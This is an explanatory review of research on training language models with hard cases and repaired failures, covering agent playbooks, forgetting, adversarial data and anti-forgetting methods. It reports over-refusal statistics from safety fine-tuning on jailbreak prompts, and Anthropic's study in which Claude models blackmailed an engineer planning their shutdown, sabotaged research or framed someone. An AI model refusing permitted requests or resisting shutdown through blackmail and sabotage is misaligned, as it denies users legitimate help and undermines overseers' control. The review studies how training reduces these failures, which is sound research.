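Playbooks that only grow can fail more severely. *DeepEdu-F* (2026) followed an ACE agent that could add entries but never change or delete them, on a task of labelling numbers in financial reports. Accuracy peaked at 57% after 150 steps. By step 1,000 the playbook had 919 entries and about 147,000 tokens, and accuracy was below 7%. In 72% of cases the grader could no longer extract an answer, so much of the collapse came from losing the required format. *SAGE* (2026) reports a milder case on the same task, where a prompt grew to about 12,000 tokens of rules for telling labels apart and transferred poorly to the test set.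 On AppWorld, the same method converged on short prompts.

Agents can't be relied on to delete their unhelpful rules, because they are poor judges of them. In one of Pham and colleagues' playbooks, one rule was always to pass a non-empty answer when finishing a task. Many AppWorld tasks should be finished without an answer. With this and similar rules in the prompt, the model wrongly gave one on 69% of those tasks, compared with 37.5% without those rules. Yet the model that reviewed each attempt had tagged the rule as helpful 123 times and never as harmful. That reviewer had seen only whether tasks passed or failed. When it could see which checks had failed, it wrote no such rule. Vassilyev and colleagues' starting playbook already contains the rule with its missing condition, which is to pass an answer only if the task requires one.

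Pham and colleagues instead measure what the rules do. They sort a playbook into eight blocks of related rules and run practice tasks, including or omitting each block at random. Then

effect of a block = average success with it − average success without it

Every run provides evidence about all eight blocks, so this takes far fewer runs than omitting one block at a time. It is still too imprecise to measure the effect of a single rule. With 400 pass-or-fail runs, their formula gives a standard error of up to 5 percentage points, and one rule rarely changes the success rate by that much. They keep the blocks with a positive effect, then use fresh practice tasks to choose among the trimmed playbooks, the complete ones and no playbook.

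This raised average success to 66.9% across two ways of writing playbooks, three models and three benchmarks. Average success was 55.5% with complete playbooks, 54.1% with no playbook, and 53.8% with playbooks trimmed by the agent's own judgement. Most of the benefit therefore came from testing the playbooks, which otherwise barely changed average success. The playbooks drew on successes as well as failures, and none of the rules came from errors chosen because the model had made them with high confidence.

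## How does training on hard cases harm other behaviour?

Besides causing forgetting over a long series of repairs, training on hard cases can make a model start refusing harmless requests, pass a test without behaving better elsewhere, or lose facts it knew because the new ones resemble them. The experiments below used hard cases, unknown facts and errors of any kind. None selected cases by confidence, and probably few of the cases were confident errors.

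### Refusing harmless requests

The clearest evidence of overcorrection comes from safety training. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) trained two Llama models, with 8 billion and 3 billion parameters, each on the harmful requests it handled worst.

1. They took 5,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection of requests written to get past safety training, and sampled 64 responses to each.
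2. Three classifiers voted on whether each response was harmful. The share of harmful responses became the prompt's difficulty score.
3. They kept the prompts that had drawn both harmful and safe responses. The larger model had 2,388 of these.
4. For each prompt they picked one of the model's own safe responses at random as the training target.
5. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on the hardest half of the prompts and another on a random half.

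Two more copies were trained on the same halves, but with a harmless lookalike after every harmful prompt. Each lookalike had the style of the harmful prompts but asked for nothing dangerous, and its target was a helpful answer from the model itself. A control copy was trained only on ordinary harmless prompts. The table shows the results for the larger model, in per cent.

| Training data | Harmful responses | Harmless lookalikes refused | Ordinary requests refused |
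|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 | 22.4 | 4.5 |
| Ordinary harmless prompts | 12.8 | 32.4 | 4.7 |
| Hardest half | 2.1 | 83.8 | 32.0 |
| Random half | 3.1 | 78.6 | 35.7 |
| Hardest half and lookalikes | 5.1 | 49.0 | 14.3 |
| Random half and lookalikes | 7.9 | 30.0 | 16.7 |

Without harmless lookalikes in the training data, the model learned to refuse almost anything written in the style of the harmful prompts, and about a third of ordinary requests. Training on the random half did nearly as much damage, so hardness was not the main cause. The safe responses were presumably mostly refusals, so the model could lower its loss by refusing every prompt in that style, and nothing in the training data discouraged this.

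Adding lookalikes to the training data removed much of the damage, though the model still refused them more often than before training. Adding them also reduced safety somewhat. On a second set of harmful prompts, the copy trained on the random half and lookalikes gave harmful responses 4.4% of the time, compared with 3.2% for the original model and 2.9% for the copy trained on the hardest half and lookalikes.

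When the mix included harmless lookalikes, choosing the hardest half lowered harmful responses by 2.8 points and raised refusals of lookalikes by 19 points. If a model received equal numbers of harmful prompts and lookalikes, it would refuse about seven more lookalikes for each harmful response it avoided. For the smaller model, harmful responses fell by 3.4 points and refusals of lookalikes rose by 13.8. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how bad the harmful responses are and how common each kind of request is.

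A developer could also make the model safer by keeping the random half and adding fewer lookalikes. Linear interpolation between the two random-half results gives a refusal rate of about 58% at a harmful-response rate of 5.1%, compared with 49% for the hardest half. By this estimate, hard cases offer the better trade-off. But the actual refusal rate for the random half may well be lower than the interpolated one, and Gupta and colleagues didn't test any mixtures in between.

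Most of the "hardest" prompts were not confident failures. The hardest half of the larger model's pool starts at a score of about 9%, so it includes prompts that the model handled safely about nine times out of ten. Only 115 of the 1,194 prompts drew harmful responses at least 80% of the time. The five prompts that drew a harmful response every time were dropped from the training data because the model had no safe response of its own to copy. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a stronger model could write one. About 9% of the lookalikes were also dropped, because the model refused them in all four attempts, and these were the requests it most needed to learn to answer.

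### Passing the test without improving elsewhere

A repair can also be too narrow. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to correct a failure that Anthropic had found in its Claude models. In fictional scenarios, models working as agents with a strong goal sometimes used unethical means to reach it, such as blackmailing an engineer who planned to shut them down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over three such tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime).

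The team first had Claude write tens of thousands of similar scenarios, and fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it had behaved well. The rate of misbehaviour fell only to 15%. They then sampled new responses with an extra instruction to think carefully about ethics and rules, and removed the instruction before training. In these responses the model explained why it was declining to misbehave, and training on them lowered the rate to about 3%. Training on nearly three times as much data lowered it to about 1%.

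This training was close to what a developer would do after finding a failure and generating many variations on it, though it was not strictly failure replay, because the scenarios were new and the transcripts contained only good behaviour. The model learned to handle new scenarios of the same kind, but its results did not improve on a separate automated audit covering many other kinds of misbehaviour.

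Kutasov and colleagues regard training on near-copies of a test as a risk in itself, since it removes the symptom that the test was designed to detect. Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on scenarios close to its blackmail test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, yet it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Anthropic's shorter account, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. The score therefore can't distinguish Haiku 4.5, which was trained on near-copies of the test, from later models that were not.

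Several alternatives generalised better. In the most efficient one, users describe an ethical dilemma they face and the model advises them. For example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether to let automated defences act more often without human approval. The model faces no temptation itself and takes no actions, but three million tokens of this "difficult advice" lowered misbehaviour on the original tests as much as 85 million tokens of near-copies did. The resulting model also had the best overall audit result of the experimental models compared.

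The advice data differed from the near-copies in subject, but Claude had also rewritten each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. Without this rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training. Using training data that doesn't resemble the test is therefore not enough, and the quality of the reasoning in the responses seems to matter at least as much.

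The team also trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving well, none of them written to resemble the tests. This lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment with smaller models, those first trained on such documents kept their advantage through later reinforcement learning. Adding varied instructions and unused tools to ordinary safety exercises also helped a little.

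To correct a failure of judgement, a developer should store a correction that gives reasons, and include situations that look quite different from the original. This helps less with a fact such as Australia's capital, where there is little to reason about.

### Pairs that may be beyond the model's ability

Some hard cases may do harm because the model is not capable enough to learn from them. Gao and colleagues found that dropping the hardest preference pairs improved general chat quality, and they tried to find out why.

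They measured difficulty by splitting the pairs in half, training a model with DPO on one half, and computing its loss on each pair in the other. They repeated this with three random splits. Under the DPO formula, a pair that the training hasn't affected has a loss of −log(0.5), or 0.69. A higher loss means that training on the other pairs has moved the model towards the worse answer.

This differs from measuring confidence, because every pair starts with the same DPO loss however confident the model is. The hardest pairs conflict with the rest of the data, for example a pair whose preferred answer is curt when most preferred answers are detailed.

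Gao and colleagues trained four models of seven to nine billion parameters on pairs sorted from easiest to hardest. The models' answers improved at first, then got worse as training reached the difficult pairs, and win rate fell by 9.4% overall. Shuffling the easy pairs made little difference, so the benefit came from leaving out the hard pairs rather than from sorting.

Mislabelled pairs seem to explain little of the harm. The team reversed the preference in the hardest 40% of pairs, which didn't help. This is a weak test, because if a quarter of those pairs were mislabelled, reversing them all would leave three quarters wrong. In a better test, the team reversed only the pairs that a separate scoring model judged to be mislabelled. This raised Mistral-7B's win rate from 15.1% to 15.4% on a chat benchmark that corrects for answer length, while dropping the hardest half of the pairs raised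 it to 27.1%. The comparison is informative only if the scoring model can recognise wrong labels. Changing the learning rate or mixing random pairs into the sorted ones didn't prevent the decline either.

How hard a pair is seems to depend partly on the model's ability. The team trained Qwen models with three, seven and 14 billion parameters on one dataset. The smallest did best with the easiest 64% of the pairs, and the largest did best with the easiest 81%. Three sizes of one model family and a single dataset are thin support for a general rule, but a seven-billion-parameter model also benefited more from its own difficulty ranking than from the smallest model's. A developer who moves to a larger model should probably retry the cases that the smaller one couldn't learn.

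Dropping hard pairs leaves the errors in them uncorrected. If a pair damages general quality but contains an error that matters, putting the correction in the prompt could be safer than training on the pair.

### Facts the model doesn't know

Teaching a model unfamiliar facts can damage its recall of familiar ones. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) showed this with Google's PaLM 2-S in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They asked the model each question with ten different prompts, sampling repeatedly, and called a fact unknown if no answer was right. They then fine-tuned the model on various mixtures of known and unknown facts.

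The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When unknown facts made up half the training set, accuracy on new questions peaked at 43.0% after a few passes through the data, when the model had learned few of the unknown facts. Accuracy fell to 38.8% after 50 passes, when it had learned them all. Training only on unknown facts was far worse. Accuracy on test questions that the original model had answered correctly with every prompt fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% at the end.

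Stopping early avoids most of this damage, but it doesn't help a developer who wants the model to learn the new facts. Replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know" has a similar limitation. It raised accuracy on the questions the model answered from 43.0% to 61.8%, but the model answered only 58.7% of all questions, so the share of all questions answered correctly fell from 43% to about 36%.

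The most useful facts to train on were those for which the model's top answer was right with some prompts and wrong with others. Training only on these gave 43.6% accuracy, compared with 40.5% for facts the model always got right and 37.5% for unknown ones. This suits failure replay, because a model that answers "Canberra" when asked plainly and "Sydney" when the user mentions a school project is failing on this kind of fact.

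Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) partly explain the damage in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They repeated the experiment with open models, mainly a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested it on other facts it had known beforehand. Accuracy on these peaked at 93% and then fell to 78% as the model learned the unknown facts. When they trained it only on known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

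To find the cause, they taught the model which countries invented places belonged to. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others were random codes. After a million invented facts, accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points with the realistic names and by no more than four with the codes. With 10,000 facts, the drops were 10.3 and 2.1 points. Names that were partly code caused intermediate drops, which were larger when the model's internal representations of the names were closer to those of real cities.

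A simplified model of memory predicts this pattern. When training teaches the model one new fact, the push on an old answer is roughly

(a term that depends on the answers) × (the overlap between the model's representations of the two subjects)

Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also makes the model more likely to place Milan in Greece, because it represents the two names similarly. The old answer changes if these shifts add up to more than its lead over the alternatives, so facts with the smallest leads are most at risk.

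This seems to conflict with Jin and Ren's finding that similarity barely predicts forgetting. But they compared whole tasks with training examples of many kinds, while Kaplan and colleagues compared names within a single type of question. A developer who adds facts about capitals should therefore closely test questions about other places, along with a broad sample of unrelated questions. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), which reviews this research, gives another reason for the broad sample. It cites evidence that newly taught answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts, so "Canberra" might start to appear where it doesn't belong.

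Kaplan and colleagues got the best results with self-distillation. They trained the model on known facts for one pass and kept a frozen copy. Then they trained it on all the facts, with an added penalty whenever its output probabilities moved away from the copy's. Accuracy on the old facts fell by only about two points, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as before. Penalising changes to the weights protected the old facts far less. Training only the attention layers, the parts that move information between words, also preserved the old facts, but the model learned only 1% of the new ones.

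The experiment didn't separate confident errors from other unknown facts. Self-distillation should make confident errors somewhat harder to correct, because the frozen copy also gives the wrong answer a high probability. Suppose the copy gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.95, "Canberra" 0.03 and "Melbourne" 0.02. With the experiment's settings, the two parts of the loss balance when the trained model's probability for "Canberra" reaches about 0.63. If the copy instead gives them 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, the balance is at about 0.72. "Canberra" becomes the most likely answer in both cases, but its lead is smaller when the model started out confident in "Sydney".

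### Questions written to fool a model

Instead of waiting for failures, a developer can pay people to write questions that a model gets wrong. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested this in a randomised study, *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They gave crowdworkers short Wikipedia passages and assigned them to write questions either normally or with a bonus for each question that the model BERT answered wrongly. They built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each from the results. The table shows the percentage of questions that another model, RoBERTa, answered exactly correctly after training on each set.

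| Training questions | Earlier test written to fool BERT | DROP (numerical reasoning) | SQuAD | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled BERT | 30.2 | 34.1 | 60.0 | 37.0 |
| Random draw from writers trying to fool BERT | 31.3 | 38.1 | 65.4 | 43.3 |
| Written normally | 20.0 | 24.4 | 66.4 | 47.0 |

Training on questions written to fool the model improved results on similarly adversarial tests, including DROP, but worsened them on most others. Training RoBERTa on only the questions that succeeded gave worse results on all four tests than training it on a random sample from the same writers. This may be partly because the successful questions covered some kinds of question less well. In validation sets of 1,130 questions each, 148 of the normal questions began with "when", compared with 50 of those that had fooled BERT, probably because BERT was good at questions about dates. Mislabelled questions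 may also have contributed, since other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions.

In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) got a more favourable result by continuing for much longer. Their workers wrote statements about ten passages, and the model had to judge whether each one followed from its passage. Over 20 rounds, one group wrote without a model, one tried to fool a fixed model, and one tried to fool a model that the team retrained after every round.

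Training on ordinary statements gave the best results for the first four rounds. By the end, training on statements aimed at the retrained model worked better, giving 84.4% accuracy on a test written by experts and 26% fewer errors than training on ordinary statements. The targeted statements were also more varied, though each cost about twice as much to collect.

Differences in test data help reconcile these findings. Wallace and colleagues tested on the same ten passages they had trained on, whereas Kaushik and colleagues tested mostly on other datasets. When Wallace and colleagues also tested on outside datasets, none of the three kinds of training data had a clear advantage. They also trained on all the verified statements, including those that hadn't fooled the model, so their success doesn't support keeping only the failures.

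Neither study recorded how confident the models were. Writing statements to fool a retrained model worked significantly better than writing them to fool a fixed one, which favours refilling a failure buffer with the current model's errors. Some of the benefit carried over to ALBERT, a newer model that no writer had tried to fool. It reached 85.8% with those statements and 83.1% with ordinary ones, a gain about half the original model's.

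## How can a repair be tested, and its side effects limited?

A developer has to test the model on questions that were not in the buffer to tell whether it was repaired or only memorised the answers. They also have to count the correct answers the repair broke to judge whether it was worth making. Several safeguards limit this damage, but some work by weakening the correction.

### What to test

The table shows a test for a model that used to answer "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital.

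| What to test | Example | What a bad result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Stored cases | The original question | Training was too short or too weak |
| Rewordings | "Name the Australian capital" | Overfitting to the stored wording |
| New cases of the same kind | Turkey's capital | Overfitting to the stored facts |
| Lookalikes | Australia's largest city | Overcorrection |
| Previously correct answers | Norway's capital, long division | Forgetting |
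| Confidence on new questions | Wrong answers scoring above 0.8 | New confident errors |

When a repair corrects an isolated fact, the fairest test is to reword the original question, because learning Australia's capital doesn't help the model name Turkey's. Testing on new cases matters more when the model's mistake was in its method.

The developer should split the questions by group before training. "Which country's capital is Canberra?" belongs in the same group as the original question, and copies of a mathematics problem with different numbers also form one group. Suppose a buffer holds 50 facts in 20 wordings each. The developer should set aside ten whole facts, with all their wordings, as new cases. For the other 40, the developer can train on 15 wordings and keep five for the rewording test. If the developer instead set aside 200 of the 1,000 questions at random, practically every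 fact would appear in both training and testing, so a model that had memorised the 50 answers would pass.

Testers should run the original model on the same test again, because some answers change by chance. Suppose it has a 30% chance of getting each of 1,000 questions right. The first run would produce about 700 failures. On a second run, with no training in between, the model would get about 210 of those right and about 210 of the other 300 wrong. These changes would look like a repair that fixed 30% of the errors and broke 70% of the correct answers. Confident errors are more stable, but the previously correct answers may not be.

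### How stable accuracy can hide damage

Accuracy on a familiar test can stay level while a model gets worse in other ways. In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100,000 worked mathematics solutions and compared the model after three and ten passes through the data.

| | After 3 passes | After 10 passes |
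|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems | 75.6% | 76.4% |
| The same problems with a harmless opening sentence added | 74.1% | 72.4% |
| Average of six less familiar tests | 60.2% | 58.1% |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.145 | 0.204 |

A developer who looked only at the first row would keep the later version, but its perplexity on the reference solutions was about 4.5 times as high. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so a higher value means that the model assigns the text a lower probability. This isn't an error in itself, since most problems have several valid solutions. But the model's answers had become less varied, and sampling many answers to a problem was less likely to produce a correct one.

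The differences in accuracy are small, and one of the six tests accounts for nearly half the drop. The change in calibration is more worrying for a developer trying to remove confident errors. Ruan and colleagues measured calibration error by grouping answers by confidence and averaging the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. After ten passes, most answers had a confidence above 0.9. They attribute this to each pass lowering the probability of every alternative to the reference token, including valid ones. A failure buffer may repeat far fewer examples far more often, so the risk is probably greater there.

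Calibration error is an average, so a developer should also count the wrong answers given with confidence above the buffer's threshold. This count can rise even if the average improves, for instance when the improvement comes from the model becoming suitably confident in its correct answers.

Ruan and colleagues recommend one to four passes and suggest choosing the version with the highest validation accuracy among those whose validation perplexity stays within a limit. They also tested a remedy that needs no further training, averaging the weight changes after three and ten passes. The resulting model scored 78.5% on the school problems and 61.4% on the six other tests, better than either version alone.

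### Would other training have done as well?

Even a repair that passes every test may owe nothing to the choice of cases. In the experiment with noisy school mathematics described earlier, training on ordinary clean examples came within a point of training on selected failures. A fair comparison needs at least three copies of the same model:

- one trained on confident errors,
- one trained on the same number of errors chosen without regard to confidence, and
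- one trained on the same number of random examples.

All three copies should get the same number of training tokens and steps, the same style of correction and the same share of general replay. The developer should check the labels equally carefully in each set, because a confidence threshold selects a disproportionate share of mislabeled examples. If the first two copies do equally well on new confident errors, selecting by confidence added nothing. If all three do equally well, the improvement probably came from the extra training itself.

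Confident errors may also cluster in a few topics. Drawing the second set from the same topics would show whether confidence matters apart from topic. The test also needs enough cases. With 100 new cases, a fix rate of 60% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so a ten-point difference between two copies of the model could easily be chance.

### Weighing fixes against new errors

A rare failure leaves little room for side effects. The overall change in accuracy is

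(share of use with the failure × share of it fixed) − (share of use that was correct × share of it broken)

Suppose a model fails in this way on 0.5% of questions and answers the rest correctly. A repair fixes 60% of new cases of the failure but breaks 0.5% of the answers that were correct. Over a million questions, it fixes 3,000 answers and breaks 4,975, so overall accuracy falls by about 0.2 percentage points. To avoid lowering accuracy, the repair can break no more than about one correct answer in 330.

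Detecting such a low rate requires a large test. If a repair breaks none of 1,000 previously correct answers, the developer can be about 95% confident that the true breakage rate is below 0.3%. With 200 answers, the same result only rules out rates above 1.5%.

The 1,000 answers should be a random sample of real use. Lookalikes need a separate calculation because the repair breaks them more often, but they come up less. If they make up 1% of use and the repair breaks 20% of them, overall accuracy falls by 0.2 percentage points.

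Accuracy also counts all errors equally, although confident errors do more harm where people check only the low-confidence answers. In the example above, the repair would still be worthwhile if each error it fixed did more than about 1.7 times as much harm as each error it caused. That is plausible only if the new errors are low-confidence.

### A repair system with a regression test

Pioneer Agent, the retraining system from the noisy mathematics experiment, tests each repair on a failure set and on a regression set of cases the model previously got right. By default, the agent accepts a new model if it scores at least 96% on the failure set and gets no more than two regression cases wrong. It also runs the failure and regression tests from the previous version to catch the return of errors it had already fixed. If a new version does worse, the agent goes back to the old one.

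The training data is 40% to 60% corrected failures, 25% to 35% similar-looking inputs with a different correct answer, and 10% to 20% examples replayed from the model's earlier fine-tuning data. Each round starts from the base model instead of the last repaired one. Lin and colleagues got their best retention in a similar way, by retraining the original model once.

Atreja and colleagues tested the system on a small model that sorts customer requests into 30 types, using the public dataset CLINC150. The model had misclassified 453 of 2,999 requests, an accuracy of 84.9%. Many errors followed a pattern. For example, the model mistook 39 of the 40 misclassified flight-status questions for questions about the time, probably because both often start with "how long". The agent trained a new model on 1,254 examples, which got 450 of the 453 failures right and kept 197 of 198 previously correct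 answers. One of the three remaining failures was a labelling mistake. When the agent added 17 examples aimed at the other two, accuracy on the failure set fell from 99.3% to 98.5%, so the agent went back to the earlier version.

The paper summarises this as an improvement from 84.9% to 99.3%, but the first figure covers all the requests and the second only the failures. The corrected failures were also part of the training data, so the 99.3% doesn't show how the model would handle new requests of the same kinds.

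The regression test suits this problem better than a rare one, because failures made up 15% of use and the repair would have been worthwhile even if it had broken several per cent of the correct answers. The same test would be much too lenient for a failure that makes up 0.5% of use. In that case, a repair that breaks 1% of correct answers, three times the break-even rate, has about a 68% chance of breaking no more than two of 198 correct answers.

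Atreja and colleagues also ran seven simulated deployments in which the logs became steadily noisier. The agent's model never got worse, but the procedure guaranteed this by keeping the old version whenever a new one scored lower. A developer who uses a test to decide which version to keep should reserve a separate test for the final measurement, because the best of several scores tends to overstate how well the chosen version performs.

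Pioneer Agent also tries to bring confident errors to a person's attention. It adjusts the confidence score using the model's past accuracy on that type of answer:

adjusted confidence = w × past accuracy + (1 − w) × original confidence

With w at 0.5, a confidence of 0.95 drops to about 0.68 for a type of answer the model gets right only 40% of the time. A system that sends answers below 0.8 to a reviewer would now send this one. The adjustment reduces the harm from errors that a repair has missed, though it doesn't correct the model.

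### Mixing in general data

General replay has the best record of the safeguards. It prevented much of the forgetting in the experiments by Lin and colleagues and by Jin and Ren. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that it can also help the model learn the new material, even though part of each batch is unrelated to that material.

They trained models with 150 million parameters on web text, then fine-tuned them on four million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions. Some runs mixed more web text into the fine-tuning, with the total number of training steps held constant. To measure the benefit, Kotha and Liang calculated how much more target data ordinary fine-tuning would have needed to reach the same loss on new target text. The answer was 1.87 times as much for instructions, 1.49 for mathematics and 1.09 for code. (A caption in the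 paper gives the 1.87 to mathematics.)

The benefit also appeared in models with eight billion parameters. Adding general instruction data improved accuracy on a web-navigation task by up to 4.5%, more than adding demonstrations from a different web-navigation task did. Adding general text improved question answering in Basque by up to 2%. Both experiments used public data in place of the model's own training data, which is encouraging for developers who don't have the original data.

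These results measure performance on a new target domain, not forgetting. General replay helped most when the target material was rare in the original training. When three quarters of the target data had already appeared there, replay no longer helped and sometimes did harm. The statement that Canberra is Australia's capital presumably appeared many times in a model's training data, so general replay may not make that correction easier to learn. For such errors, the reason to use general replay is still to protect the model's other answers.

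The main drawback of mixing in general data is the extra computation. If a share ρ of the training steps goes to general data, the same amount of repair takes 1 ÷ (1 − ρ) times as many steps. Training on batches with one quarter buffer cases therefore takes four times as many steps as training on the buffer alone.

### Safeguards that hold back hard cases

Other safeguards don't require old data. They reduce the influence of the examples to which the model assigns the lowest probability, on the assumption that these do the most damage. But a confidently wrong model always assigns the right answer a low probability, so these safeguards would also reduce the influence of the examples meant to correct it.

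Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues (2025), in *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting*, give each example a fixed weight before training starts:

weight = e^(−loss ÷ τ)

FLOW weights each training example using the original model's loss on it and a constant τ, normally the median loss over the training set. An example at the median gets a weight of 0.37, and the weight shrinks quickly as the loss rises above that. When Gemma 2 2B was fine-tuned on mathematics, it scored 62.6% on school maths problems with FLOW and 63.4% with standard fine-tuning. Its accuracy on a programming test fell from 28.4% to 26.8% with FLOW and to 16.8% with standard fine-tuning.

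In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) instead ignore the loss on individual tokens with a perplexity above 2.5. A token's perplexity is 1 divided by the probability the model gives it, so this filter excludes tokens with a probability below 40%, usually 20% to 24% of the total. They fine-tuned another version of Gemma 2 2B on Python exercises. Its scores on other tasks fell by an average of 38% with standard training but did not fall with the filter.

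That comparison probably overstates the filter's benefit, because the standard training was unusually destructive. It lowered the model's score by 22% even on Python exercises. Ignoring a random quarter of the tokens also removed most of the damage to performance on other tasks, reducing the drop to 8.6%. In a test with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, lowering the learning rate far enough cut the drop from 35% to 1.6% without any filter. The filter still did somewhat better in each case.

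Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, leave the examples alone and change the size of each training step. Their argument has two parts. One step can change the model's old answers only as much as the learning rate times the size of the gradient allows, and the gradient can be no larger than a constant times the square root of the loss. For small steps, this gives approximately

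forgetting in one step ≤ constant × learning rate × √loss

The FINCH method therefore divides a base learning rate by the square root of the recent average loss, up to a cap. If the average loss is 4, the rate is half what it would be at a loss of 1. The formula gives an upper limit on forgetting, and the actual amount may be far lower. The proof also covers a simpler training algorithm than the one used in the experiments, so the main evidence for the method is its experimental results.

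The three methods treat a confident error very differently. In the earlier example, the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.03 when it is confidently wrong and 0.35 when it is hesitant. The table shows how strongly each method pushes the model towards "Canberra" if the median loss is 1. For FINCH, the recent average loss is assumed to equal the loss on this case, and the learning rate is set to 1 at a loss of 1.

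| Method | Confident error | Hesitant error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| FLOW | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| Ignoring tokens above a perplexity of 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| FINCH | 0.52 | 0.63 |

The token filter can never repair a one-word error made with probability above 0.6, because the right answer then has a probability below 0.4. FLOW could also cancel a repair if the developer combines it with general replay. For example, if three quarters of the training examples are ordinary and the median loss is 0.5, the weight on the confident Canberra case falls below 0.001. FINCH instead slows training on the whole batch, so "Canberra" keeps its full influence relative to the other examples.

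Prashant and colleagues compared all three methods on a task where the model had to learn unfamiliar facts from the biographies of invented authors. The table shows their results for Qwen3-4B, with all changes in points. TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions. The Brier score, also measured on TruthfulQA, is the average squared gap between the model's stated confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so an increase is bad.

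| Method | Accuracy on new facts | Four general tests | TruthfulQA | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.5% | – | – | – |
| Standard fine-tuning | 83.5% | −9.6 | −13.9 | +14.7 |
| FLOW | 77.5% | −8.0 | −11.7 | +12.8 |
| Token filter | 53.8% | +0.6 | −0.7 | +1.9 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 | −2.6 | +9.1 |

The token filter preserved the model's other abilities, but the model learned almost nothing. FLOW reduced the improvement by a fifth and prevented little of the damage. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model lost 12.2 points on the general tests with FLOW, compared with 9.0 with standard fine-tuning. With FINCH, both models learned as much as with standard fine-tuning and lost far less. A small constant learning rate could not replace FINCH, because Qwen3-4B then reached only 65.8% on the new facts.

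FLOW probably reduced performance in mathematics so little because easy examples can teach much of the same method as hard ones. But an easy example about one author teaches nothing about another author's birthplace. Correcting a confident factual error is more like learning the biographies, so FINCH is the more promising choice. The comparison is indirect, because the model is unlikely to have held firm wrong beliefs about invented people. Calibration worsened considerably even with FINCH.

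Ruan and colleagues' second remedy for over-memorization does the opposite of FLOW and the token filter. It multiplies each token's loss by 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability, so training concentrates on what the model has not yet learned. "Canberra" would get a push of 0.94 in the confident case and 0.42 in the hesitant one. After ten passes, their model averaged 60.9% on the six less familiar tests, compared with 58.1% for standard fine-tuning. All six tests covered mathematics or science, so the results don't show whether this weighting protects unrelated skills.

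A developer could combine these ideas by filtering a correction's wording but not its answer. In a long worked solution, the filter would ignore unusual phrases the model doesn't need to copy and keep the corrected step and the final answer at full weight. None of these experiments tested that combination, and it requires someone to mark which tokens contain the correction.
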